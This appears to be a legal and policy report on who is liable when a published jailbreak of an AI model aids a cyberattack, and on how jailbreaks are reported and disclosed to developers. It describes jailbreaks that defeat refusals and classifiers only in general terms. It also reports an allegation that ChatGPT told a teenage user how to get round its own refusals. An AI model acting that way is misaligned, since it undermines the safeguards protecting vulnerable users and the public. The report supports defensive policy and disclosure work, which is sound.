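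Academic writers disagree about how much the "product" label should matter. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should stop asking whether a thing is tangible and let a claim proceed when it arises from something that exposes society to grave, widespread harm. Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, replies that courts do care about the definition and carefully separate the parts of a system that count as a product from those that don't. Sayidali's view seems the safer prediction of what a trial judge will do. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, is more doubtful that strict liability will reach language models, because courts usually see software as a service. The main authority offered for this is thin, a 1984 California case about sales tax on punch cards.

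*Garcia*'s dividing line is a little awkward for the clinic's patient, because the developer will say that the harm came from the model's answers, which are words. The patient will reply that it came from a missing or weak safeguard, and can cite *Garcia*, where the judge counted the lack of a filter for indecent content as a design matter. The kind of output may also help the patient. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat a mushroom guide as a product after two readers ate the wrong mushrooms and needed liver transplants. But the court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because they are technical tools. Working attack code seems closer to a chart than to a mushroom guide.

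Free speech is a separate obstacle to liability. A commentator at AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output and so would defeat most tort claims. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

### Is a jailbreak misuse or alteration?

If a court accepts that the model is a product, its maker will next point out that the attacker used it in a way nobody intended. American law has several categories for unintended use, and which one applies affects who wins.

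An unintended use is one the maker didn't have in mind, such as standing on a chair to change a light bulb. Misuse is careless, prohibited or plainly improper use, such as driving a family car at twice the speed limit. An alteration is a change to the product itself, such as sawing the guard off a machine.

The design-defect test in Section 2 of the Restatement's product liability volume covers only foreseeable risks, and the drafters' comments apply this limit to all three categories of defect. Comment m limits liability to uses that a seller can reasonably be expected to foresee, and does not require precautions against every conceivable abuse. Comment p directs courts to consider foreseeable misuse and alteration in deciding whether the maker should have chosen another design. It adds that some conduct is so unreasonable, unusual and costly to prevent that the maker need not design against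 it.

Under the Restatement, calling a jailbreak "misuse" does not by itself defeat a product liability claim. A developer that spends heavily on preventing jailbreaks can hardly argue that they are unusual, but it can more plausibly argue that they are costly to prevent.

Some states have written misuse and alteration into statutes, and Michigan's defines both. Misuse includes using a product contrary to the maker's instructions or warnings. Alteration is a material change made after the product leaves the maker's control, including the removal of a safety feature. The maker is not liable for either unless it was reasonably foreseeable, and the judge decides whether it was.

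Under those definitions, jailbreaking a hosted model is misuse. The attacker types a request, the developer's servers process it, and the model remains unchanged and under the developer's control. The developer could reply that a jailbreak has the same effect as sawing off a guard, because it stops a safety feature that would have worked. The effect is the same, but the patient can answer that nobody removed anything, and that a safeguard that certain wording can bypass is more like a guard with a gap wide enough for a hand.

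A person can misuse an open-weight model by jailbreaking a downloaded copy with a prompt, or alter it by retraining it until it no longer refuses. Retraining changes the product's files, so it is an alteration on almost any definition. The distinction between misuse and alteration could decide a case in New York, but it would make little difference in Michigan if both were foreseeable.

### Machines with the guards removed

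New York's rule comes from *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). Reed-Prentice sold a plastics-moulding machine with a safety gate that kept the operator's hands away from the moulds. The buyer made beads on a continuous cord that the closed gate obstructed, so the buyer cut a hole in the gate. A 17-year-old operator's hand went through the hole and the moulds crushed it. Evidence suggested that Reed-Prentice knew or should have known that the gate did not suit this work, and the jury found Reed-Prentice partly liable.

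New York's highest court threw out the verdict. It held that a manufacturer must design a product that is safe when sold, but is not responsible if someone later makes a substantial change that destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". The court said foreseeability does not apply where a third party abuses a product by "consciously bypassing built-in safety features".

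A developer sued in New York would certainly quote that phrase, which read alone describes a jailbreak almost perfectly, but the rule applies to changes made after the product has left the manufacturer's possession and control. Reed-Prentice had sold the machine years before and could not repair the gate remotely. The developer of a hosted model still possesses and controls the model, and sells access to it. The comparison works much better for an open-weight model that someone has retrained, because the developer has given up control and a user has deliberately disabled the protection.

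New York has also limited the rule. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), falling rolls of paper injured a man driving a forklift with its overhead guard removed. The guard was made to be detachable, and the court let the claim continue because a jury might find that the manufacturer had purposely designed the forklift for use without it. *Lopez* is a greater concern for a developer that offers customers a setting to switch off a safeguard than for one whose safeguards fail.

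*Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) created a larger exception. Luis Liriano, also 17, lost his hand in a supermarket's meat grinder after the guard had been removed. Hobart had sold the grinder with a guard but no warning against using the machine without it, and later learned that many buyers were removing the guards. New York's court held that a manufacturer not liable for the design under *Robinson* may still be liable for failing to warn about foreseeable modifications. A federal appeals court then upheld Liriano's verdict. The jury had assigned 5% of the blame to Hobart and 95% to the supermarket, and at a second trial Liriano was found responsible for a third of the injury.

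The court's reasoning is more useful for the clinic than the result, since Liriano might have heeded a warning and a criminal would not. The court treated warnings differently partly because adding one costs far less than designing a machine that nobody can tamper with. Blocking one known jailbreak on a hosted model is likewise far cheaper than building a model that nobody can jailbreak. A court that took cost seriously might therefore refuse to excuse a developer from blocking a known jailbreak merely because preventing all of them is impossible. How far the law requires such work after a sale is a separate question.

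### Poisoned medicine

The guard cases involved employers who wanted faster production. *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988) involved a poisoner, which makes it the closest of the older cases to an attack by a stranger. Diane Elsroth died in 1986 after taking Tylenol capsules from a bottle that an unknown person had opened, laced with cyanide and returned to a shop. The manufacturer already knew of this risk because seven people in the Chicago area had died in the same way in 1982.

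After those deaths, the manufacturer had switched to a glued box, a plastic band around the cap and a foil seal under it. A federal regulation listed all three as options for tamper-resistant packaging. No packaging could stop every determined tamperer, and the law did not require it to. The judge weighed the packaging's risks against its usefulness and ruled for the companies without a trial.

A developer with layered safeguards would want a court to treat it like Johnson & Johnson in *Elsroth*. Both companies knew that criminals would try to defeat their safeguards, and both used several barriers because no single one was enough. *Elsroth* is good authority that a product is not necessarily defective when a safeguard fails and someone dies.

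Two differences help the patient. The Tylenol maker met a public standard for packaging, while American law has no equivalent list of approved safeguards for language models. Also, nobody had published instructions for opening that package unnoticed, then told the manufacturer about them while the bottles were still in its warehouse. If somebody had, the judge would have had to consider whether the packaging was still reasonable on the day each bottle shipped.

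The source of the danger also differs. The poisoner brought the cyanide and used the capsules only to deliver it, whereas a jailbroken model may itself supply the skill to break into a network. That makes it fairer to hold the developer responsible, provided the model supplied something the attacker lacked.

### Snapchat's speed filter

The photo-sharing app Snapchat once had a filter that showed the user's speed. In 2015 a Georgia driver using the app hit Wentworth Maynard's car at more than 100 miles an hour, according to the suit, and left him with brain damage. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), the company argued that it had no duty to design against a driver's deliberate lawbreaking, and the lower courts agreed.

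The Georgia Supreme Court reversed. It held that a manufacturer must use reasonable care in choosing between designs to reduce reasonably foreseeable risks, with no blanket exception for risks from a third party's misuse of the product, even if that misuse is intentional or unlawful. The Maynards had alleged that Snapchat's maker, Snap, knew drivers were using the filter at such speeds as a kind of game, and that it had warned users not to use the app while driving. The court treated the warning as one sign that Snap could foresee the danger. It left causation for the lower courts.

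*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) rejected another defence. Three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at over 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them had opened Snapchat's speed filter. Snap relied on Section 230, the federal statute that protects online services from liability for publishing other people's content. A federal appeals court held that the statute did not apply because the parents were suing over Snap's design of its own product. It did not decide whether the design was negligent. A plaintiff suing over a model's missing safeguard can use the same reasoning, and can also argue that the model's answers are not another person's content.

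*Maynard* fits the clinic patient's case because the injured man wasn't using the app, the user broke the law and ignored the company's warning, and the company could have changed the feature for everybody at any time. The comparison is weaker in one respect. Snap's filter allegedly invited the dangerous conduct, and drivers didn't have to defeat any safeguard to use it, whereas a jailbreaker works against the design. A jury may reasonably feel that a company that tried to prevent the harm deserves more sympathy than one that made a game of dangerous driving.

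Sharkey also infers from *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019) that a developer may be liable for a defective model even if a third party introduces the dangerous element. In that case, the US Supreme Court required makers of ship equipment to warn about asbestos parts that others had added later. Sharkey's inference stretches the case considerably. The decision applied maritime law and concerned warnings, and the equipment needed the added parts to function, while a model functions without a jailbreak.

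### Weighing a safeguard's risks and benefits

Together, these cases mean the patient must prove that the safeguards themselves were badly designed. Most states would judge that by some form of risk-utility test. Sharkey notes that few states have adopted the Restatement's strict version, which always requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, but a plaintiff who can identify a specific alternative has a stronger case in any state.

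National Law Review expects this proof to be difficult for language models, because no line of code corresponds to a particular answer. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that developers do not know precisely why a model makes the choices it does. This is less of a problem in a jailbreak case, because the patient can point to safeguards outside the model, such as a classifier or a rule that suspends accounts after repeated warnings. Engineers can add, remove and test these safeguards without rewriting the model.

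The patient's expert would have to show that the alternative was available in time, that it would have blocked the requests this attacker made, and that its drawbacks were acceptable. Most of the argument is likely to be about the drawbacks, mainly the number of harmless requests the alternative would refuse.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested classifiers designed to block requests for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by about 24%. Given figures like these, a jury could easily find that a product without comparable protection was defectively designed. But harmful hacking requests are harder to identify than chemical weapons requests,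 because people who defend networks ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

Since malicious requests are rare, even a small error rate adds up. Take an invented service that receives ten million requests about computer security, of which a thousand are malicious:

| | Current classifier | Stricter classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests blocked | 800 | 950 |
| Share of harmless requests refused | 0.1% | 1% |
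| Harmless requests refused | about 10,000 | about 100,000 |

The stricter classifier stops 150 more malicious requests and refuses 90,000 more harmless ones, or 600 for each additional malicious request stopped. That is probably a good trade if most of those refusals delay a student by a few minutes and one of the 150 requests would have shut down a hospital. It may not be if the refusals stop hospital security staff from analysing an attack in progress. The Restatement's comment f covers this second possibility, since an alternative does not count as safer if it introduces other dangers of equal or greater magnitude.

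The patient should therefore argue for a narrower alternative rather than a stricter classifier in general. A filter aimed at the technique posted on day 0 would refuse very few harmless requests, since few people phrase an innocent question as a jailbreak. Looser limits for vetted professionals, which OpenAI already offers, also make stricter limits for everyone else less burdensome. Competitors' products are useful evidence too. FAR.AI found some models far easier to break than others, so the developer of a weak one would struggle to argue that nothing better was possible, though it could still ask how many harmless requests the better-defended models refuse.

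Whether the patient can use the narrow filter may depend on which date the court chooses. Section 2 requires a product to be defective "at the time of sale or distribution". A meat grinder has a single such date, but a hosted model has no obvious equivalent. If the court uses the launch date, the jury must ignore the post on day 0 and any filter based on it. If the court treats each answered request as a new distribution, the jury would examine the model as it stood on day 6, when the developer had held a report for four days. The second reading fits the facts better because the attacker used the version the developer was running on day 6. No court appears to have decided the point for a language model.

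The patient would have an easier case in California. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This matters because the developer has the refusal statistics and the test results, and it loses on that question if the evidence is unclear.

### What an ordinary consumer would expect

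Under the older consumer-expectations test, a plaintiff doesn't have to identify an alternative design. Ayanian notes that Adam Raine's parents have pleaded this test in their suit against OpenAI over their son's suicide.

The consumer expectations test works well when people can judge a product's safety from everyday experience, as when a new car's brakes fail. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to roughly those cases and sent questions that depend on technical trade-offs to the risk-utility test. Parents may well have firm expectations about what a chatbot should tell a child who mentions suicide. But it is hard to say how well ordinary users expect a model to resist a jailbreak they have never heard of. Many have seen other jailbreaks on social media and may expect very little resistance.

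The patient's claim is also harder because the patient is not a consumer of the model. California has protected bystanders under strict liability since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), where the court reasoned that they deserve more protection than buyers because they cannot inspect the product or choose another. But the right to sue does not settle whether the product should be judged by the bystander's expectations or the consumer's.

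In *Horst v. Deere* (2009), a father backed a riding mower over his two-year-old son and severed both of the boy's feet. The mower was designed to stop its blades in reverse, but the father had used its built-in override. The family wanted the jury to consider what a bystander would expect. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that an ordinary consumer's expectations govern even when a bystander is hurt, and it upheld the verdict for Deere. A Wisconsin statute has since replaced that test for design defects, but the same reasoning could weaken the claim of the clinic's patient elsewhere, because people who buy access to a language model often want fewer refusals. The risk-utility test suits a bystander better because it counts harm to everyone.

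### OpenAI's misuse defence in *Raine*

*Raine v. OpenAI*, in California, is the best-known case in which a developer has argued that a user got around its safeguards. Adam Raine died by suicide at 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' *First Amended Complaint* pleads design defect and failure to warn, each under strict liability and negligence. The case does not involve a published jailbreak, and Adam himself was the user who got past the safeguards.

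The parents point to an alternative design that OpenAI allegedly already had. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), their complaint alleges that OpenAI had technology that blocked users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This is a shrewd choice because OpenAI can't easily call its own working technology infeasible. OpenAI could still argue that cutting off a suicidal teenager mid-conversation is also dangerous.

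In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*. It relied on terms that bar teenagers from using the service without a parent's permission and forbid users to discuss self-harm with it or bypass its protective measures. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) adds that the company denied causing the death, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it.

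Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told TechCrunch that OpenAI was blaming everyone else, and was even blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the very way the company had programmed it to act. The family also alleges that ChatGPT suggested how he could get past its refusals. If they can prove that, the "unforeseeable use" part of the defence looks very weak.

A rule against bypassing safeguards is not a strong defense in any case, because a company that writes one has foreseen that people will try. In *Maynard*, Snap's warning against using its app while driving likewise showed that it had foreseen that use. A rule is also a poor substitute for a safer design. Under the Restatement's comment l, a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product generally has to do so, and may not rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. Under Section 18, contract terms do not bar an otherwise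 valid product claim for personal injury from a new product.

The causation argument is more serious, and a jury that blamed OpenAI might also assign part of the fault to Adam. California law would then reduce the award by his share, even under strict liability.

No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence yet. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated *Raine* with eleven other suits against OpenAI and stayed them all until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). In October, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported four more suits that the lawyers expected to join the group. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately that week, and their complaints also allege that some of its guardrails are easy to circumvent.

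Much of the defence would fail in the clinic case. The patient never accepted any terms of use and did nothing wrong, so the award could not be reduced for the patient's fault. The developer could still cite the attacker's breach of the terms to argue that the attacker deserves most of the blame, and a jury would probably agree. But the breach would not prove that the safeguards were well designed. If the developer's records showed that it had noticed the attacker's account breaking the rules before day 6 and left it open, the terms would hurt the developer's case more than they helped it.

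## How jailbreaks are reported and published

In the clinic case, the jailbreak was public two days before the developer received a report of it. People who find flaws in ordinary software normally report them to the developer before publishing, and an established system helps them do so. Only parts of that system exist for jailbreaks, so a developer may learn of a jailbreak late, or a researcher may see little reason to tell the company first.

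### Coordinated disclosure in software

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the vendor and publishes only after a fix or an agreed period. The report has enough detail for the vendor's engineers to reproduce the flaw. They confirm it, write a fix and send it to customers while the researcher keeps quiet. This period is called the embargo. The researcher, the vendor or both then publish an account of the flaw, so that customers who haven't installed the fix know they should.

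A researcher who gets no answer from a vendor, or who finds the same flaw in several vendors' products, can go to a coordinator, which prevents any single vendor from suppressing the finding indefinitely. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, founded in 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how it receives reports, coordinates fixes among the affected vendors and publishes advisories once the fixes are out.

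Researchers set a deadline for publication so that a slow vendor can't keep them silent indefinitely. Ninety days is a common limit, largely because of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software and has published on schedule even when a vendor had no fix ready. CERT/CC's default is 45 days. These limits are customs rather than law, and researchers often shorten them when attackers are already using a flaw.

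Anthropic and OpenAI follow similar practices when they find flaws in other people's software. Anthropic tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to issue a fix before details become public, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), which tracks flaws Claude has found in open-source programs. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, OpenAI may still publish if it and the vendor disagree materially about severity or patching.

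### Why jailbreaks fit the system badly

A software flaw is usually a mistake in an identifiable piece of code, and correcting the code removes it. A jailbreak rarely results from a single mistake, and a developer that blocks one version may leave similar ones working. OpenAI gave this as a reason for excluding model safety issues from its first bounty programme in 2023, stating in rules quoted by TechTarget that they "are not individual, discrete bugs". Google has likewise argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both positions could be right, since a developer may be able to block the reported class quickly and still have no defence against the next one. That is not a reason to refuse the report.

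The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that a conscientious researcher might want to notify a dozen organisations, and that filling in all their forms could take a day or more.

Publishing a jailbreak tends to help attackers more, and potential victims less, than publishing a software flaw. An attacker who reads about a software flaw often still has difficult technical work to do, whereas almost anyone can use a jailbreak posted in full. When a vendor announces a flaw in a clinic's software, the clinic's IT staff can install the fix that afternoon, but they can't do anything about a weakness in a chatbot the clinic doesn't use. Publishing a jailbreak can still push a slow developer to act, warn other developers and show customers how far to trust a model's safeguards.

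The appropriate embargo also depends on how the model is released. An embargo for a hosted model need not allow time for customers to install a fix, but for an open-weight model there may never be a safe date to publish the jailbreak.

### What the companies offer

When Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the field in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. At both companies, the route depends on what the jailbreak gets the model to do.

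| Channel | Who can submit | Secrecy terms | Reply promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Secrecy agreement covering everything | No deadline announced |
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | Open programme, but jailbreaks only case by case | None announced | No deadline announced |
| Anthropic, weapons-related jailbreaks | Invited researchers | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix | "Timely feedback" |
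| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No agreement, but researchers coordinate the timing | No deadline announced |
| Anthropic, other jailbreaks | Anyone, by email | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google | Any user, through feedback buttons | None | None |
| Meta | No dedicated route | – | – |
| SpaceXAI | Anyone, by email | None announced | None |

The weapons-related programmes pay selected participants for universal jailbreaks. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its biological bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The NDA for the earlier version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

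Anthropic's equivalent covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak and explained that limiting entry to invited researchers would let staff respond promptly. In an update that May, the company took the unusual step of also accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had found on social media or other public forums. This suits day 2 of the clinic case, when the person reporting a jailbreak may only have seen someone else's post, but it doesn't cover hacking.

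After restoring access to Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, Anthropic opened a separate programme for jailbreaks related to hacking on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave regard it as much more open than usual. The programme pays nothing, but anyone can submit without an NDA. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other companies.

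Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened this channel because of outside pressure, not because hacking is the graver risk. The timing supports them, since the US government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw the model. There is also a safety reason for treating biological weapons and hacking differently. Working instructions for a biological weapon remain dangerous after the developer fixes the model that produced them, but software vendors can repair many of the flaws that a hacking jailbreak exposes.

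A jailbreak that fits none of these programmes is harder to report. OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from the public Safety Bug Bounty it launched in March, but may reward a flaw that opens a direct path to "user harm" and has a discrete fix. Read literally, "user harm" does not cover harm to the clinic's patient, who never used the model, although OpenAI might well read the term more generously. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days, but only under its policy for technical vulnerabilities, which expressly excludes jailbreaks. It has since raised its top bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses, and the new rates apply to vulnerabilities in its software (Pogorelec, 2026).

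Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its main security bounty, but in its rules, as of May 2026, it invites people to report them by email with enough detail to reproduce the problem. It promises to acknowledge submissions within three business days, though it is unclear whether this covers emailed jailbreaks. Another Anthropic document gives a different address for reporting jailbreaks, so a researcher who gets no reply may wonder whether they used the right one.

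Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google relies on feedback buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that users can mark an answer as unsafe but get no acknowledgement and can't describe the method. A separate form for reporting unlawful content comes with a warning that Google may take no action. SpaceXAI directs model problems to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply and had no way to find out whether anyone at the company had read the report.

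### A survey of 264 vendors

The exclusion of jailbreaks goes well beyond a few famous companies. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) took 264 firms from product lists by the market research company Gartner and looked for each firm's policy on receiving reports of flaws. They found policies for 168 firms, while the other 96 (36%) had no reporting channel. Only 48 of the 264 firms (18%) explicitly mentioned AI problems.

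The researchers then recorded which AI problems each policy accepted:

| Problem | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Extraction of the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |

Companies were readiest to accept reports of threats to data or to their own intellectual property. Google rejected jailbreak reports partly on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first reason makes sense if the person at risk is another Google customer whose account someone might break into. It doesn't account for harm outside the session, such as when a clinic's patient is hurt because of what an attacker does with the answers.

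The headline figures have several limitations. Gartner's lists include many sellers of data-analysis tools, the firms most likely to have no channel, while only 8% of the companies that build models lacked one. The jailbreak figures come from just eleven policies, and the survey ended in August 2025, before Anthropic opened its cyber programme. Google and Meta exclude jailbreaks, but Piao and colleagues still place them among the most active supporters of AI vulnerability reports, because both publish clear rules and encourage other kinds of submission.

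The study also compared the policies with 1,130 entries in a public database of AI incidents. Most of the incidents involved unsafe content, but the policies concentrated on technical attacks. The companies' security programmes were therefore least open to reports of the most common kind of problem.

### Proposals for a shared system

For several years, researchers have proposed replacements for current reporting practices. An early one, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), addressed the problem that a developer and a researcher may disagree about whether a model's behaviour is a flaw. It proposed that developers document what each model is for and that disputes go to an independent panel.

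In March 2025, Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors set out a fuller plan in *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises its main proposals. Researchers would use a standard report giving the system, the time, how to reproduce the flaw and which policy it violates. Developers would open bounties to safety problems as well as security ones, and would promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. A new coordination centre would pass each report to every affected company, set a period of secrecy for sensitive flaws and handle requests to extend it. The centre would resemble CERT/CC, but it would have to trace a flaw through all the products built on a model, many of which the public doesn't know about.

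On 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that anyone can use to report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. The user first answers a few questions that classify the report, and the form then shows only the relevant fields, six of which are compulsory. The user downloads the finished report and chooses which developers, government agencies, incident databases or coordinators should receive it.

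*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to design its reporting form. Of the 12 systems, three let people report anonymously, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Many of the AI researchers consulted did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, which may explain why some jailbreaks go straight to social media.

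The tool's link to CERT/CC could be its most useful feature. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff will review reports that arrive through FLARE-AI and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers. Jailbreak reporters would then have something close to the help that software researchers have had for decades. But at its launch FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, and a developer that receives a report is not obliged to act on it. If someone had used FLARE-AI on day 2 of the clinic case, the developer might not have learned of the jailbreak any sooner than it did by email.

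### The dispute over secrecy agreements

For now, the researchers with the best access to developers usually have to sign an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these agreements protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Anthropic's weapons programme forbids participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without its express consent. A software embargo, by contrast, usually ends after a few months, and researchers can tell other affected parties in the meantime. Under the AI programmes' NDAs, it may be unclear whether a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company is free to warn others whose models are also vulnerable.

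The companies also grade the submissions themselves, often against criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a developer has an incentive to call a finding minor. An outsider who disagrees can't publish the evidence, and nobody else can check how serious the reported problems were or how long they lasted. A company may prefer not to receive unsolicited reports, because a report creates a record that an injured person could use in court.

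Barton-Cooper finds and reports jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so both have some interest in the outcome. But they describe contract terms that anyone can compare with ordinary software practice. They also cite Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme and asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, perhaps for no pay.

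The developers' strongest reason for secrecy is that anyone can misuse a working prompt. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks reflects this by scoring a technique higher when it is already public than when a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Even after a developer fixes the problem, a published prompt may still work on another company's model or help someone find a version that the fix misses.

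Barton-Cooper and Gleave largely accept that argument. They would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful answers, but would allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and to inform governments and other affected developers. The disagreement is therefore about everything other than the prompts, where the companies' position looks much weaker. A general statement that a jailbreak existed and took forty days to fix would hardly help an attacker. Telling a rival company carries some risk of a leak, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already agreed to share such information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

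Some jailbreakers refuse to sign overly strict terms and post their findings on X instead. Anthropic has warned that people without a legitimate, well-paid channel may sell their findings. Its open cyber programme is a useful test of whether a company can manage without an NDA, at least for hacking.

### The researcher's own legal risk

Someone who finds a jailbreak has probably broken the developer's terms of service, which usually forbid attempts to get harmful output or bypass safeguards. Longpre and Appel add that broad bans on "reverse engineering" or automated data collection can deter research. The developer is most likely to respond by closing the person's account. It could also sue for breach of contract, but would struggle to prove much financial loss from a few conversations.

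The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American computer-misuse law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and it sometimes lets the owner sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not exceeded authorised access, because his job gave him permission to use the database, though not for that purpose. A researcher who types unusual requests into an ordinary account has a similar defence. It could fail, because the Court left open whether a written policy can put part of a computer off limits, and a developer might argue that a classifier is a technical barrier. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban takes a bigger risk.

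Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy doesn't bind companies, and it covers only research into security flaws. A researcher might have to argue that a jailbreak is a security flaw, even though several developers have excluded jailbreaks from their security programmes.

Anti-circumvention law fits jailbreaks less well. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, or distributing tools for doing so, but safeguards that stop a model from writing malware mostly aren't there to protect copyright. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a special exemption for research on generative AI, reasoning that the obstacles researchers described came from the platforms' control over their own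 services, not from Section 1201.

Many companies reduce these risks with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of the others. But a safe harbour in a security policy may not protect work on jailbreaks if the policy excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic's security rules also limit the protection by letting the company decide in its "sole determination" whether a researcher acted in good faith. Anthropic asks researchers not to tell anyone about a vulnerability until it gives written permission. It supports their right to publish, but sets no deadline for giving that permission.

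Terms like these would not protect whoever posted the jailbreak on day 0 of the clinic case, because that person published before reporting anything. Even a researcher who complied would have a promise only from the developer, which would not stop the patient from suing.

### Could publishing a jailbreak be negligent?

The patient could sue the person who posted the technique. Foreseeability would be easy to show, because anyone who publishes a working way around a model's cyber safeguards should expect that somebody may use it for a cyberattack. The First Amendment would be a harder obstacle, because it protects the publication of a great deal of dangerous information.

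Courts have usually rejected claims that a publication led a reader to cause harm. In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), a 14-year-old died after apparently trying a sexual practice that a magazine had described. A federal appeals court threw out the verdict against the magazine because the article had not incited anyone to try it. The *Winter* court, which refused to treat the mushroom guide as a product, also rejected the readers' negligence claim because the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

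*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is the main authority on the other side. A hired killer followed a manual on contract killing to murder three people in Maryland. Another federal appeals court allowed the victims' families to sue the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. The court suggested that the First Amendment would generally bar liability where a publisher merely foresaw, or knew, that readers might misuse its information.

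Most security researchers are very different from the publisher in *Rice*. They publish to get a weakness fixed or to show that a company's claims are wrong. Under the reasoning in *Rice*, a patient suing one of them would probably have to prove that the researcher intended to help criminals. Someone who posted a complete jailbreak with advice on attacking hospitals would face a much greater risk of liability.

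A plaintiff might try to avoid the speech cases by arguing that a jailbreak is more like a tool than an idea. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a website posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. A federal appeals court agreed that computer code is speech but upheld an order to take the program down, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A jailbreak is hard to classify this way because it may be plain English written for a machine to act on. *Corley* also concerned an order under Section 1201 rather than compensation for an injured stranger. No court appears to have decided whether publishing a jailbreak can be negligent.

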